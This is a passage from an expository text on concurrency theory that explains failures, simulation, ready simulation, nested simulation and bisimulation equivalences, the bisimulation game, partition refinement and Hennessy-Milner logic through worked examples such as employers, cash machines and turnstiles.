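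It remains to show that no coarser equivalence meets the requirements. Suppose that p and q are not failures equivalent, and let ⟨σ, X⟩ be a failure pair of p but not of q, swapping p and q if necessary. Let k be the process that performs σ and then offers a choice between exactly the actions in X. In p ∩ k, the process p can reach a state after σ that refuses X, and the run then stops, so σ is a completed trace of p ∩ k. It is not a completed trace of q ∩ k, because either q can't perform σ or every state q reaches by σ allows some action in X, so the run can continue. So p ∩ k and q ∩ k are not completed trace equivalent. Any equivalence that identifies p and q and is compositional for ∩ must also identify p ∩ k and q ∩ k, which violates the requirement about completed traces.

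In pair A, the failure pair ⟨a, {b}⟩ is in F(ab+ac) but not in F(a(b+c)), so the proof gives k = ab, the partner we used above.

Readiness is also compositional for ∩ and finer than completed trace equivalence, but it makes distinctions that these requirements don't need. For example, the lamps distinguish ab+ac from ab+ac+a(b+c), even though the two are failures equivalent and so no partner running in step can deadlock with one and not the other.

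Full abstraction depends on the choice of operations, and other operations need finer equivalences. For example, let p;q run p until it can do nothing more and then run q. The processes a+a(b+c) and a+ab+a(b+c) are failures equivalent, because both may stop after a and a stopped process refuses everything. When each is followed by c, the stopped state becomes a state that can do c. The second process can then refuse c after a, since its middle branch must do b first, but the first can't. Van Glabbeek notes that this kind of composition preserves failures equivalence if we treat successful completion as a separate event, which distinguishes a finished process from a stuck one.

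Another operation gives some actions priority over others, so that a lower-priority action can happen only when no higher-priority action can. Suppose in the login example a program prints whenever it can and searches only when it can't print. The printing server's search is then never used, and the two systems become ab+a(f+ce) and ab+a(f+cd). Only the first has the trace ace. The original systems are ready equivalent, so neither failures equivalence nor ready equivalence is compositional for priorities. According to van Glabbeek, failure trace equivalence isn't compositional for priorities either, but ready trace equivalence is.

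Renaming actions, a simpler operation, can break equivalence in the version with finite refusal sets. An observer limited to finite offers can't tell the machine that picks a number from its faulty copy. But if we rename all the codes to a single action b, "enter the right code", the faulty machine can refuse b after a and the sound one can't.

### One button at a time

With switches, the process acts on its own and the observer only restricts it. In an alternative that goes back to Milner, the machine does nothing until the observer presses a button. Each action has a button, and the observer tries them one at a time. If the process can start the action, the button goes down and a green light stays on until the action is complete. If it can't, the button doesn't move and the observer may try another. The observer records the sequence of accepted and refused actions.

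This machine can test only one action at a time, whereas the switches can offer a whole set. But a process doesn't change state when it refuses an action, so refusing {b, c} is the same as refusing b and then refusing c. We can therefore replace every finite refusal set in a failure trace with a sequence of single refusals without losing information. So the one-button machine gives failure trace equivalence with finite refusal sets, which for image-finite processes is the same as ordinary failure trace equivalence.

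The result depends on the observer being able to try another button after one doesn't move. If the observer has to stop at the first refusal, the test is weaker than failures. For example, it can't distinguish ab+ac from ab+ac+a, which may also stop after a. In both processes, either b or c may be refused after a, but only ab+ac+a can refuse both in the same run.

Without the green light, the observer can't tell whether a button is stuck because the action is impossible or because the previous action hasn't finished. A stuck button then doesn't show that the process refuses the action, so the machine can test only trace equivalence.

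### When every action gets an answer

We can turn any process into a model like de Blanc's, in which every action always produces an observation. For each state and each action x not in the state's menu, we add an arrow from the state to itself labeled (x, "nothing happens"). Each original arrow keeps its action and gains the observation "accepted".

The traces of the new model are exactly the records of the one-button machine on the old process. Two image-finite processes are therefore failure trace equivalent exactly when their extended models are trace equivalent. The refusal of b in a{b}ce is now an ordinary event, so the two login systems have different traces.

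An agent can use such an event to work out which hidden state it is in. After the agent logs in to the first system, its set of possible states is {b+cd, f+ce}. If it tries to print and nothing happens, the set shrinks to {f+ce}, so the agent can predict that a search will use the new catalogue.

Menus can become observations in the same way. If a text game lists the available commands after every move, the list is part of what the player sees, so a trace of the game contains the menu at every step. Trace equivalence for such a game is therefore as fine as ready trace equivalence for the game without the lists.

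The coin under the cup is different, because heads and tails are two results of the single action of lifting the cup. If we label the arrows (lift, heads) and (lift, tails), the failures machine has a separate switch for each. An observer could turn off (lift, tails), leave (lift, heads) on, and detect that the coin had already landed on tails. But an agent can't lift a cup on the condition that it finds heads. So failures equivalence with these labels separates two models that no agent could tell apart.

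We can restrict the tests to those an agent could carry out, in which the tester chooses an action at each step and accepts whatever observation follows. Refusals then never block a run, and its success depends only on the sequence of actions and observations. If two finite models have the same traces, they also have the same infinite traces, so every run possible with one is possible with the other. Must testing and may testing then both give trace equivalence, so the coin that is still spinning is equivalent to the coin that has landed.

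## Simulation and ready simulation: copying a system in mid-run

In the job application example, the employer settles the answer either at the interview, as in a(bc+bd), or on receiving the application, as in abc+abd. These are the processes of pair B. An observer of single runs can't find out which employer they are dealing with, even with lamps that show the menu at every step. In both processes, a run that goes as far as it can produces one of two records:

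- {a} a {b} b {c} c ∅
- {a} a {b} b {d} d ∅

Switches don't help either, because what a state refuses depends only on its menu.

An observer who can also copy the process after action a can tell the employers apart, because only a(bc+bd) allows one copy to end in an offer and the other in a rejection. We can write this observation as the formula a(bc⊤ ∧ bd⊤), which holds of a process if some a-step leads to a state that allows both bc and bd. It holds of a(bc+bd) but not of abc+abd.

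### Matching steps

A simulation is a relation R between processes such that whenever p R q and p –a→ p′, there is some q′ with q –a→ q′ and p′ R q′. If some simulation relates p to q, we say q can simulate p. Two processes are simulation equivalent if each can simulate the other, possibly by two different relations.

The process a(bc+bd) can simulate abc+abd. To show this, we relate the two start states, relate both bc and bd to bc+bd, and relate each later state to its identical counterpart. But abc+abd can't simulate a(bc+bd). After a, we must relate the state bc+bd to bc or to bd. If we choose bc, bc+bd can take the b-step that leads to d, and bc can match it only by moving to c, which can't do d. If we choose bd, the b-step that leads to c has no match. So the processes in pair B are not simulation equivalent.

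Copying a system in mid-run corresponds to adding "and" to the trace formulas, so that a formula can require several things of the same state. A state q can simulate p if and only if q satisfies every such formula that p satisfies. If q can simulate p, it can match the steps by which p satisfies a formula, so q satisfies the formula too. For the converse, suppose q satisfies all of p's formulas and p –a→ p′. Then some a-step from q leads to a state that satisfies all the formulas of p′. Otherwise, for each state q′ that q can reach by an a-step, we could pick a formula that holds of p′ but not of q′. Joining these formulas with "and" and putting a in front would give a formula that holds of p but not of q, which contradicts the assumption.

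If q can reach infinitely many states by a, the joined formula is infinitely long, and the observer needs infinitely many copies. Suppose a machine responds to a by picking one whole number to reject, then accepts every other number as a code. A variant sometimes rejects nothing. An observer with finitely many copies can try only finitely many codes, and the original machine may also accept all of those. With one copy for each number, the observer can see every code accepted, which never happens with the original.

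Observations that use finitely many copies are enough to determine whether one process can simulate another when both are image-finite, but may not be enough when only one is. For example, a clock that ticks forever is image-finite, while a process that picks any whole number on its first tick and stops after that many ticks is not. Every observation that uses finitely many copies is possible with both, but the second process can't simulate the clock, because its first tick fixes how many are left.

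If q can simulate p, then every infinite trace of p is also an infinite trace of q. Simulation equivalence therefore accounts for infinite runs, as infinitary trace equivalence does, but it avoids the problem of equations with two inequivalent solutions. An equation is guarded if the unknown process occurs only after an action, as in X = aX + a. Van Glabbeek (2025) proves in *Unique Solutions of Guarded Recursive Equations* that, for a broad class of process languages, guarded equations have only one solution up to simulation equivalence. Let P be the process with a branch of a-steps for each finite length and no endless branch. P solves X = aX + a under infinitary trace equivalence, but not under simulation equivalence. P cannot simulate aP + a, because aP + a can reach P after one step, with the number of remaining steps still open, whereas P fixes that number in its first step.

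### The undo button

Van Glabbeek suggests that an undo button may be more natural than a copier. The machine stores every state it passes through, and each press takes it back one state. From there the process may choose differently, just as a player who reloads a saved game may win a battle they lost before. With a(bc+bd), the observer may see an application, an interview and an offer, press undo twice, and then see an interview and a rejection. With abc+abd, the two undos lead back to a state in which the answer is already fixed, so the second interview ends as the first did.

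An agent can't usually copy or rewind its environment, but it can do both with a model in its memory. For the coin under the cup, the model where the coin is still spinning has the same traces as the model where it has landed. If the agent copies each model after the toss and lifts the cup in both copies, the spinning coin may show heads in one and tails in the other, but the landed coin shows the same face in both. Copying therefore lets the agent detect when a model settles an outcome, even if every action in the model always gets a response.

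### What copying alone misses

Simulation alone can't distinguish the cash machine ab from ab+a, which sometimes stops with the card inside. The process ab+a can simulate ab by using its own ab branch. In the other direction, ab can simulate ab+a because we can relate the stopped state of ab+a to the state b of ab, and the stopped state has no steps to match. The two machines are therefore simulation equivalent, even though they differ in their completed traces and hence in their failure pairs.

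Here we need a different relation for each direction, because b can simulate a stopped process but a stopped process can't simulate b. A single relation that worked in both directions would be a bisimulation, and the two machines aren't bisimilar.

Simulation equivalence is therefore neither finer nor coarser than failures equivalence. It separates pair B, which failures equivalence identifies, and it identifies ab+a with ab, which failures equivalence separates. The same two examples show that it is incomparable with completed trace, readiness, failure trace and ready trace equivalence. The spectrum cannot be ordered in a single line from coarse to fine, because an observer of traces can gain the ability to notice refusals or to copy the system, and each ability distinguishes some systems that the other does not.

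As a test of correct implementation, simulation has the same flaw as trace inclusion, because every process simulates 0, the cash machine that never switches on.

### Ready simulation

We can remove this flaw by also giving the copying observer one of the earlier devices. Adding only the display that goes blank when the process stops gives completed simulation, in which p R q also requires that p and q have both stopped or neither has. This separates ab+a from ab. But it still identifies a(b+c), which always offers coffee and tea, with a(b+c)+ab, which sometimes offers only coffee, because b+c can simulate b and neither has stopped.

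If we add the lamps, we get ready simulation, which requires related states to have the same menu:

- if p R q and p –a→ p′, then q –a→ q′ for some q′ with p′ R q′;
- if p R q, then I(p) = I(q).

Two processes are ready simulation equivalent if there is a ready simulation in each direction. This equivalence separates the two drinks machines, because the coffee-only state has the menu {b} and a(b+c) cannot reach a state with that menu by a.

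Adding the switches instead of the lamps gives the same equivalence, so failures and readiness no longer differ once the observer can copy the system. To check that the menu is exactly X, the observer offers one copy everything outside X and sees it refuse, then uses a separate copy to perform each action in X. Refusing once and refusing throughout a run no longer differ either, because the observer can test a refusal on one copy and continue the run with another. Milner's one-button machine with an undo button also gives ready simulation equivalence for image-finite processes. Without the green light, the observer can conclude nothing from a stuck button, and the machine tests only simulation equivalence.

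An agent that must accept whatever observation follows its action is in a similar position. If it lifts the cup and finds tails, it hasn't shown that heads was impossible. Its tests on copies reveal only which simulation formulas hold. It can't distinguish a coin that is always still spinning after the toss from one that is sometimes spinning and sometimes already showing heads, because all the copies of a spinning coin may happen to come up heads. Only the frequency of such agreement would be evidence, and these equivalences ignore frequencies.

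### Operators as observers

We get failures equivalence if we can run a process in step with others and observe completed traces. A richer set of operators for building systems may let us distinguish more processes. In *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (1995), Bloom, Istrail and Meyer start from Milner's language CCS, in which two programs count as the same only if they are bisimilar. They ask which operators we would have to add so that any two processes that are not bisimilar have different completed traces in some larger system.

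There is a trivial answer, an operator that takes two processes and emits a signal if they are not bisimilar. Bloom and colleagues reject it because it assumes that bisimilarity matters, which is what it is supposed to justify, and a similar operator would justify any other relation. They also found no one who wanted it in a programming language, and it makes it undecidable in general which steps a process can take.

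They therefore consider only operators defined by rules in what they call the GSOS format. A rule specifies a step of f(X₁, …, Xₙ) based on what its arguments can and can't do next. Each premise has the form "Xᵢ –a→ Y" or "Xᵢ can't do b". The state after the step can be any term built from the arguments and the states they moved to. Running two processes in lockstep fits this format, since the rule for an a-step of X ∩ X′ has the two premises "X –a→ Y" and "X′ –a→ Y′".

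A rule can have premises about what an argument can't do, which lets us define operators such as p;q, which starts q once p can do nothing more. A rule may also use the same argument several times, which allows copying. For example, double(X) performs an a-step of X and then runs two independent copies of the state X reached.

The GSOS format excludes rules that depend on how a process is written. Such a rule could let an operator act on the term 0 but not on 0+0, although neither can do anything. The format also excludes premises about what happens more than one step ahead, because combining them with premises that a step is impossible makes it possible to write rules for a process that can take a step exactly when it can't. Any finite set of GSOS rules uniquely determines the steps of every process, gives each process finitely many steps, and defines operators that preserve bisimilarity.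 Bloom and colleagues argue that each obvious way of loosening the format breaks at least one of these guarantees.

Their main theorem covers finitely branching processes with finitely many actions and no silent steps. Two such processes are ready simulation equivalent exactly when replacing one with the other in any system built with GSOS operators leaves the system's completed traces unchanged.

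One half of the proof shows that GSOS operators preserve ready simulation. Suppose q can ready-simulate p, and a rule lets a system containing p take a step. If the rule requires p to do a, q can also do a and reach a related state. If it requires that p can't do b, q can't do b either, because p and q have the same menu. The same rule therefore applies with q in place of p, and the resulting systems again have related parts. When the system containing p stops, the matching system containing q also has an empty menu and stops, so every completed trace of the first system is a completed trace of the second.

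The other half turns observations into test systems. For finitely branching processes, ready simulation equivalence means satisfying the same formulas built from ⊤, "and", aφ and ¬a, where ¬a holds if a is impossible. Bloom and colleagues add two GSOS operators to CCS, one that copies a process on request and one that lets a tester allow a process a single step at a time. With these they build a test system for each formula φ:

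- for "φ and ψ", the system copies the process and tests one copy for φ and the other for ψ;
- for aφ, it asks the process to do a, emits t if this succeeds, and goes on to test φ;
- for ¬a, it asks the process to do a and emits f if this succeeds.

The process satisfies the formula exactly when the test system has a completed trace with no f and one t for every action that the formula requires. The formula a(bc⊤ ∧ bd⊤) requires five t's. The test can produce five with a(bc+bd), one for a and two for each copy, but at most four with abc+abd, because one of the copies gets stuck after b. The two added operators need no premises saying that an action is impossible, because a refusal shows up as a run that ends without emitting f.

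The theorem limits which processes GSOS operators can distinguish. A third employer, abc+a(bc+bd), sometimes commits to an offer on receiving the application and otherwise leaves the answer to the interview. This employer is ready simulation equivalent to a(bc+bd), who always leaves it to the interview. The process abc+a(bc+bd) can ready-simulate a(bc+bd) through its own second branch. In the other direction, we relate the committed state bc to bc+bd, which has the same menu {b}, and then relate c to c. The two processes are not bisimilar, but replacing one with the other in any system built with GSOS operators leaves the system's completed traces unchanged.

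A more practical example is an unreliable communication link that accepts a message, waits, and then delivers either the message or a notice that it was lost. In one model the link can lose the message only during the wait, and in another it can also lose it on receipt. The two models are ready simulation equivalent but not bisimilar, so, as Bloom and colleagues point out, a protocol might count as correct up to bisimulation with one model and incorrect with the other.

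They conclude that computational distinctions should rest on observable differences "at the terminal", and that bisimulation is useful for proving programs correct but doesn't define correctness. Korver (1993), in *A Theory for Simulator Tools*, reaches a similar result for software that lets a user step through a process. He counts two processes as equivalent if the tool allows the same sessions with both, and proves that no "reasonable" tool of this kind gives bisimulation equivalence. Researchers still disagree about how powerful an observer to assume.

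### Possible futures and nested simulation

Ready simulation does not distinguish the employers abc+a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) because it checks only which actions are impossible at the next step. After an application to the first employer, a rejection may already be impossible, but the menu doesn't show this because it lists only the next step, the interview, and a rejection could come only after that.

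Possible-futures equivalence does record this. A possible future of p is a pair ⟨σ, X⟩ such that p –σ→ q for some q with T(q) = X, so X is the set of traces the process can still perform from q. Two processes are possible-futures equivalent if they have the same possible futures. The pair ⟨a, {ε, b, bc}⟩ is a possible future of abc+a(bc+bd) but not of a(bc+bd), whose only possible future after a has the set {ε, b, bc, bd}.

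Possible-futures equivalence is finer than readiness, because the menu of a state consists of its traces of length one. But it doesn't include the power to copy. Suppose that some offices allow an applicant to withdraw (w) before the interview. In one firm, these offices settle the answer during the interview and the others settle it afterwards. In a rival firm it is the other way round:

a(w+bc+bd) + ab(c+d) and a(w+b(c+d)) + a(bc+bd).

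Both firms have the same possible futures. In each firm, after an application, the two kinds of office have the same remaining traces, except that one also has w. After the interview, the answer may be a fixed offer, a fixed rejection or still open. But only the rival satisfies the formula a(w⊤ ∧ b(c⊤ ∧ d⊤)), which describes an office where one copy can withdraw while another reaches the end of the interview with both answers open. Possible-futures equivalence is therefore incomparable with both simulation and ready simulation equivalence.

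The 2-nested simulation equivalence is finer than all three. A 2-nested simulation is a simulation that relates only simulation equivalent processes, and two processes are 2-nested simulation equivalent if one exists in each direction. *When Are Prime Formulae Characteristic?* (2024) states the extra condition more simply, requiring that p can also simulate q whenever p is related to q. This separates abc+a(bc+bd) from a(bc+bd), because any simulation of the first by the second must relate bc to bc+bd, and bc can't simulate bc+bd. Simulation equivalent processes have the same traces and so the same menus, which is why 2-nested simulation determines possible futures and ready simulation.

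Van Glabbeek describes a machine for testing 2-nested simulation equivalence, but calls the power it needs rather unnatural. Whenever the process is idle, the machine would have to display which simulation formulas hold in the current state and which don't. Operators can provide similar testing power. In *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence*, Groote and Vaandrager (1992) study operators defined by rules whose premises may look several steps ahead but can't require that a step be impossible. They prove that two processes are 2-nested simulation equivalent exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the completed traces of a system built with a large class of these operators. Neither their rule format nor GSOS includes the other, and neither can define operators that distinguish every pair of non-bisimilar processes in this way.

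| Pair of processes | Failures | Simulation | Ready simulation | Possible futures | 2-nested simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab+a and ab | differ | same | differ | differ | differ |
| a(b+c)+ab and a(b+c) | differ | same | differ | differ | differ |
| abc+abd and a(bc+bd) | same | differ | differ | differ | differ |
| the two firms | same | differ | differ | same | differ |
| abc+a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) | same | same | same | differ | differ |
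| abc+a(bc+b) and a(bc+b) | same | same | same | same | same |

Repeating the construction gives n-nested simulation. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (2021) defines the formulas level by level, starting from plain simulation formulas, which contain no negation. Formulas for n-nested simulation may negate any formula for (n−1)-nested simulation, so each level allows one more layer of nested negation.

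The last row of the table needs such a further level. In a(bc+b), after any application, an interview may lead to silence instead of an offer. In abc+a(bc+b), some applications lead to a state where an offer is possible after every interview. The states bc and bc+b are simulation equivalent, since c can simulate a stopped process, so 2-nested simulation may relate them. To express the difference, we have to say that after some application there is no interview after which an offer is impossible, which requires one negation inside another.

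## Bisimulation: matching every step in both directions

A bisimulation is a relation R between processes that meets two conditions for every action a:

- if p R q and p –a→ p′, then q –a→ q′ for some q′ with p′ R q′;
- if p R q and q –a→ q′, then p –a→ p′ for some p′ with p′ R q′.

Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Van Glabbeek traces the idea to Milner's 1980 work and credits this formulation to Park (1981).

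The upper condition alone defines a simulation. Two processes can simulate each other without being bisimilar, even if both simulations are 2-nested, because a bisimulation is a single relation that has to work in both directions. For example, the employers a(bc+b) and abc+a(bc+b) simulate each other in this way but aren't bisimilar, since only the second sometimes rules out silence when it receives the application.

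The 2-nested simulation of abc+a(bc+b) by a(bc+b) relates both bc and bc+b to bc+b. The simulation in the opposite direction relates bc+b to itself and never involves bc. A bisimulation must also relate bc to bc+b, because when abc+a(bc+b) moves to bc, the other employer can only move to bc+b. But bc+b can take a b-step that ends in silence, where it can do nothing more, and bc can match that step only by moving to c, where it can still make an offer. The two employers are therefore not bisimilar.

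The union of all bisimulations is a bisimulation, so bisimilarity is the largest one. A bisimulation is a 2-nested simulation, because it relates only processes that can simulate each other. Bisimilar processes are therefore equivalent under every notion discussed so far, including those that include infinite traces. Requiring processes to match whole sequences of actions instead of single actions gives the same equivalence, since a process that can match each step can match the sequence. If an agent doesn't know where it starts, each possible starting state in one model must have a related starting state in the other, and vice versa.

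### The game

We can also describe bisimilarity as a game between an attacker, who tries to show that two processes differ, and a defender, who tries to show that they don't. A position is a pair of states, one from each process. In each round the attacker makes a step in either process, and the defender must answer with a step in the other process that has the same label. The two states they reach are the next position. A player who can't move loses, and the defender wins any infinite play. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* uses games of this kind to compute which equivalences hold between two processes.

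Here is how the attacker wins on abc+a(bc+b) and a(bc+b):

1. The attacker moves abc+a(bc+b) to bc by an a-step. The defender's only answer is to move a(bc+b) to bc+b.
2. The attacker switches sides and moves bc+b to the stopped process by a b-step. The defender has to move bc to c.
3. The attacker switches sides again and performs c. The defender has a stopped process and can't answer.

The attacker needs both switches to win. If we forbid switching, the attacker moves only the process to be simulated, and the game decides whether the other process can simulate it. 2-nested simulation allows the attacker one switch, and each further level of nesting allows one more. Because one switch isn't enough here, 2-nested simulation treats the two employers as equivalent.

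The lecture slides *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic* prove that the defender has a winning strategy exactly when the processes are bisimilar. If the defender can win from a position, the defender can answer any step by the attacker and reach a position where the defender can still win. The set of positions from which the defender can win therefore meets both conditions for a bisimulation. Conversely, if a bisimulation contains the starting position, the defender can always answer with a step that leads to a pair in the bisimulation. The defender then never gets stuck and so wins, either because the attacker gets stuck or because the play goes on forever.

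The rule about endless plays matters for systems that never stop. Consider a turnstile that opens when someone inserts a coin and closes after one push. A simple model has two states, "closed" and "open". A more detailed model also records whether the number of visitors so far is even or odd, so it has four states. If the defender always answers a coin with a coin and a push with a push, the attacker never wins, so the models are bisimilar. The bisimulation relates "closed" to both "closed, even" and "closed, odd", and does the same for "open". An agent needs this correspondence to carry over a goal stated in terms of particular states from one model to the other.

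### Finding a bisimulation by splitting blocks

Partition refinement finds which states of a finite system are bisimilar. It starts with all states in one block, as if they were all bisimilar. In each round, two states stay together if, for every action, they can reach the same blocks of the previous round. The method stops when a round changes nothing.

The two employers have six states between them if we count the states they share only once. Here 0 is the stopped process.

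| Round | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Start | {abc+a(bc+b), a(bc+b), bc, bc+b, c, 0} |
| 1 | {abc+a(bc+b), a(bc+b)}, {bc, bc+b}, {c}, {0} |
| 2 | {abc+a(bc+b), a(bc+b)}, {bc}, {bc+b}, {c}, {0} |
| 3 | {abc+a(bc+b)}, {a(bc+b)}, {bc}, {bc+b}, {c}, {0} |

Round 1 separates states with different menus. Round 2 separates bc+b from bc, because a b-step from bc+b can reach c or 0, which are now in different blocks, while a b-step from bc can reach only c. Round 3 can separate the employers only after this split, because an a-step from abc+a(bc+b) can reach either bc or bc+b, while an a-step from a(bc+b) can reach only bc+b.

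Refinement never separates bisimilar states, because they can match each other's steps with steps to bisimilar states, which are still in the same block after the previous round. When no more blocks split, two states in the same block can reach the same blocks by the same actions, so being in the same block is a bisimulation. Each round of splitting adds at least one block, so n states need at most n − 1 rounds.

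For the turnstile, round 1 puts the three closed states in one block and the three open states in another, and later rounds leave these blocks unchanged. Replacing each block with a single state gives the two-state model, which is the smallest model bisimilar to the six-state one.

The rounds correspond to an earlier definition by Hennessy and Milner, in which p ≈₀ q holds for all processes, and p ≈ₙ₊₁ q holds if each process can match every step of the other so that the resulting states satisfy ≈ₙ. Two states p and q are still in the same block after n rounds exactly when p ≈ₙ q, or equivalently when the defender can survive n rounds of the game. Hennessy and Milner called two processes equivalent if p ≈ₙ q for every n. They proved that for image-finite processes this relation satisfies what are now the conditions for a bisimulation, and according to van Glabbeek that result inspired Park's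 definition.

### Hennessy-Milner logic

Hennessy-Milner logic adds negation to the simulation formulas, which are built from ⊤, "and" and aφ. The formula ¬φ holds of p if φ doesn't. Negation can occur anywhere in a formula, including inside another negation. For example, a¬b¬c⊤ holds of a process if, after some a, no b-step leads to a state that refuses c. It holds of the employer abc+a(bc+b), which can move to bc, but not of a(bc+b), which always moves to bc+b, where a b-step can lead to a state that refuses c. If we abbreviate ¬b¬φ as [b]φ, which holds if every b-step leads to a state where φ holds, this separating formula becomes a[b]c⊤. It holds if, after some application, every interview leads to a state where an offer is possible.

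We can read such a formula off the attacker's winning strategy. Each step adds its action, and each switch adds a negation. If the attacker's next move depends on the defender's answer, we join the formulas for the different continuations with "and". Each formula in the table is true of the process on the left and false of the one on the right.

| Left process | Right process | Switches needed | Formula |
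|---|---|---|---|
| a(bc+bd) | abc+abd | 0 | a(bc⊤ ∧ bd⊤) |
| ab+a | ab | 1 | a¬b⊤ |
| abc+a(bc+bd) | a(bc+bd) | 1 | a¬bd⊤ |
| abc+a(bc+b) | a(bc+b) | 2 | a¬b¬c⊤ |

Because the logic has unrestricted negation, it gives no one-sided comparison of processes. Suppose q satisfies every formula that p satisfies. If q also satisfied some φ that p doesn't, then p would satisfy ¬φ, and q would have to satisfy ¬φ as well, which is impossible. So p and q satisfy exactly the same formulas. An agent that removes a possibility from its model therefore can't use this logic to describe the new model as a restricted version of the old one. For that it needs a coarser order, such as simulation.

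### The Hennessy-Milner theorem

The theorem states that two image-finite processes are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of Hennessy-Milner logic.

One half holds for all processes: if two processes are bisimilar, they satisfy the same formulas. The argument is the same as for simulation formulas. Each process can match the steps by which the other satisfies a formula, and if they agree on φ, they also agree on ¬φ.

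For the other half, we show that satisfying the same formulas is itself a bisimulation. Suppose that p and q satisfy the same formulas and that p –a→ p′. We need an a-step from q to a state that agrees with p′ on all formulas. Suppose there is none. Because q is image-finite, it can reach only finitely many states q₁, …, qₙ by an a-step. Each qᵢ disagrees with p′ on some formula, and by negating it if necessary we get a formula φᵢ that holds of p′ but not of qᵢ. Then p satisfies

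a(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ),

but q doesn't, which contradicts the assumption. If q has no a-step at all, a⊤ plays the same role. The same argument with p and q exchanged gives the other condition for a bisimulation.

The proof uses image-finiteness only to make the joined formula finite. If we allow infinitely long conjunctions, the same proof works for every process. If we allow only finite ones, the theorem can fail in two ways for processes that are not image-finite.

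The joined formula may need infinitely many parts. For example, one machine picks a number as its code, and a faulty copy does the same but sometimes jams. The attacker wins in two rounds by moving the faulty copy to its jammed state and then entering the number that the defender's machine has picked. But a finite formula can mention only finitely many codes, and the sound machine may pick a code that the formula doesn't mention and so refuse all the ones it does. No finite formula therefore separates the two machines, even though their completed traces differ.

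The formula may also need unlimited depth. Suppose a process p has a branch of a-steps of every finite length, and q has the same branches plus an endless one. If the attacker enters the endless branch, the defender has to choose a finite branch and eventually runs out of steps, so the attacker wins. But if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the defender can choose a branch long enough to survive them all. So p ≈ₙ q for every n, but p and q aren't bisimilar.

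Neither failure can occur if at least one of the processes is image-finite. Van Glabbeek attributes this strengthening to Hollenberg. Suppose p is image-finite and q satisfies the same formulas but may branch infinitely. The earlier argument still shows that p can match every step of q, because it only requires p to have finitely many a-steps.

We still have to show that q can match any step p –a→ p′. Only finitely many of the states that p can reach by a disagree with p′. For each of them, we choose a formula that holds of p′ but not of that state, and we let φ be the conjunction of these formulas. Since p satisfies aφ, q does too. Hence q –a→ q′ for some q′ that satisfies φ. We already know that p can match this step, so some state r that p can reach by a agrees with q′ on all formulas. Then r also satisfies φ, so r agrees with p′, and therefore q′ does too.

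Finite simulation formulas don't have this property, since they can't distinguish the endless clock from the process whose first tick fixes how many times it will tick. With negation, the formula tick ¬tick ⊤ distinguishes them, because it holds of the process, which may stop after one tick, but not of the clock.

### An observer who controls the weather

To observe that ¬φ holds, an experimenter has to establish that φ can't be observed in any run. Each copy of the process takes only one of its possible branches, and a thousand copies might all take the same one. Milner's solution was to let the observer, who already has a one-button machine and a copier, control the "weather". He assumed that the weather determines which branch a process takes when several have the same label, and that only finitely many of its states matter for this.

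To check a¬b¬c⊤, the observer presses a, copies the resulting state, and presses b on one copy in each kind of weather. If the c-button then goes down on every copy, the observer has seen that pressing b never leads to a state that refuses c. With abc+a(bc+b), this happens if the weather when a is pressed leads to bc. With a(bc+b), there is always some weather in which pressing b leads to a state that refuses c.

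Abramsky calls this power global testing. It makes the lamps and switches of the earlier machines unnecessary, because the observer can work out the menu by trying each action on separate copies under every weather condition. According to van Glabbeek, a display that goes blank when the process stops is enough, provided that every action takes a finite time and the observer can detect idling.

Milner pointed out a drawback of assuming finitely many kinds of weather. If there are k kinds, no process can have more than k different outcomes for the same button, and k has to be the same for all processes. Dropping the assumption removes this limit, but the observer then cannot carry out the test, since it would require infinitely many copies.

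Larsen and Skou had the observer repeat trials instead of controlling the weather. They assumed that each transition has some probability, so an observer who repeats an experiment often enough can be as confident as they like of having seen every branch. For example, if each branch has a probability of at least one in ten, the chance of missing a particular branch in 100 independent trials is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Without a lower limit on the probabilities, the observer can't know how many trials are enough. Larsen and Skou used such tests to justify a version of bisimulation for probabilistic processes.

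Van Glabbeek, like Bloom and colleagues, regards global testing as a rather unrealistic ability, and he adds that an observer who had it could tell some bisimilar processes apart. Suppose one vending machine offers only coffee after a coin in sunshine and only tea in rain, while another does the reverse. Both are ab+ac, where a is inserting the coin, b is coffee and c is tea, so they are bisimilar, but an observer who controls the weather can distinguish them. An observer who repeats trials until every outcome has appeared can also see how often each occurs, and so can distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads nine times in ten, even though both have the same possible outcomes. To justify exactly bisimilarity, we would have to assume an observer who can force or wait for every outcome but must ignore which weather produced it and how often it came up.

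Bisimilarity thus equates some systems that an observer with these powers can tell apart. It also distinguishes some systems that look the same to the observer Bloom and colleagues assume, who sees only the completed traces of larger systems containing them.

An agent that holds both models in its memory doesn't need to control the weather, because it can list every arrow that leaves a state. But it can also count the states, and the two turnstile models differ in that count. Inspecting models directly can therefore distinguish between models that are bisimilar.

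### Tree equivalence and isomorphism

Two transition graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one correspondence between their states matches their start states and preserves every arrow in both directions. Isomorphic graphs differ only in the names of their states. If every state is reachable from the start, an isomorphism is the same as a bisimulation that pairs each state with exactly one state of the other graph. The two turnstile models are bisimilar, but they are not isomorphic because one has two states and the other has four.

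Tree equivalence lies between isomorphism and bisimilarity. The unfolding of a graph is a tree whose states are the paths from the start, with an arrow from each path to every path that extends it by one step. Two processes are tree equivalent if their unfoldings are isomorphic. Both turnstile models unfold into the same infinite chain of alternating coin and push steps, so they are tree equivalent.

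The unfolding of ab+ac keeps the two a-steps separate because they are different paths, while the tree of its trace set, whose states are sequences of actions, merges them into one arrow because they have the same label. Relating each path to the state where it ends gives a bisimulation between the unfolding and the original graph, so tree equivalent processes are bisimilar.

Bisimilar processes need not be tree equivalent. For example, a+a, drawn as a start state with two a-arrows to different end states, is bisimilar to a because each arrow of one process can match any arrow of the other. But its tree has two branches, while the tree of a has one.

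This example depends on how we draw a+a. Both halves of the term lead to the same process 0, so they contribute the same triple to the set of arrows, and the transition system has a single arrow from a+a, as it does from a. Van Glabbeek calls the definition of tree equivalence in terms of arrows misleading, because the arrows record whether p can become q by doing a but not in how many ways. To keep that information, we have to label each arrow with its number of copies or allow several arrows between the same two states.

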